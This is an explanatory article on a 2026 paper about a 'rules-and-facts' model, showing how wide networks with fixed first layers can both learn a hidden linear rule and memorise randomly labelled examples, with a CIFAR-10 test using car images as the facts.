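Some of what a model has to learn follows no rule. Someone learning English can work out "jumped" from "jump" but has to remember that "go" becomes "went". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses a task that requires both abilities. Each input is a random list of numbers. Most labels follow a hidden linear rule, but a fraction ε of the examples are "facts", whose labels of +1 or −1 are chosen at random. The learner has to apply the rule to new inputs and reproduce the label of every fact it has seen.

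The learner has no way to distinguish the facts from the other examples, so its training data look exactly like data with label noise. The only difference is whether fitting the random labels counts as a failure or a success, which depends on what the network is for. In the usual experiments, a network that did not fit them would be ideal, but here it would get half the facts wrong.

A linear classifier cannot both learn the rule and memorise the facts well, because the weights that express the rule contain no information about the facts. Farné and colleagues show that very wide networks with a fixed first layer can do both well. For random inputs with many dimensions, only two properties of such a network's kernel matter. One, with strength μ₁, lets the network apply what it learns from one input to others. The other, with strength μ⋆, links each input almost exclusively to itself, like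 the private features in Nakkiran and colleagues' model.

For squared error, the network learns the rule as well as any network of this type can, and also remembers every fact, when

μ⋆² ÷ μ₁² = π ÷ (2(1 − ε)²) − 1

The ratio is about 0.94 if 10% of the examples are facts and 5.3 if half of them are, so the private part needs to be larger when more of the examples are facts. If the private part is too small, the network learns the rule well only with a penalty on large weights, and it then forgets some facts. If the private part is too large, the network remembers the facts but learns the rule less well.

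Remembering every fact can add little error on new examples. When 10% of the training examples are facts and there are about 2.2 examples per input dimension, the best such network remembers every fact and gets 20.84% of new examples wrong, compared with the lowest possible error on the rule of 20.08%. The relative gap grows with more data. With a lot of data, a hundred times as many examples reduce the error of these networks about tenfold, while the lowest possible error falls a hundredfold. Farné and colleagues leave open whether some other network could match the hundredfold reduction while also remembering the facts.

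These results concern the kernel, the capacity and the regularisation. With any positive penalty on large weights, the loss has exactly one minimum, so every optimiser that reaches it finds the same solution. The optimiser can affect which solution is found when a network learns its own features, a case this theory does not cover.

Farné and colleagues tested learned features on CIFAR-10 photographs. The rule was to tell cats from dogs, and the facts were photographs of cars with random labels, which made up 1,228 of the 6,144 training images. They trained convolutional networks without explicit regularisation, froze every layer except the last, and refitted that layer with penalties of different strengths.

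With random features, the last layer that did best on new cats and dogs forgot a substantial share of the facts. Learned features in a two-layer network improved both test accuracy and memory but did not completely remove the conflict between them. In a four-layer network, the last layer with the best test accuracy still remembered every fact. The experiment does not show whether depth made the difference, and it did not compare optimisers. The facts were also easier to separate from the rule than in the theory, because they were all pictures of cars. Randomly labelling some of the cats and dogs would be a harder test.
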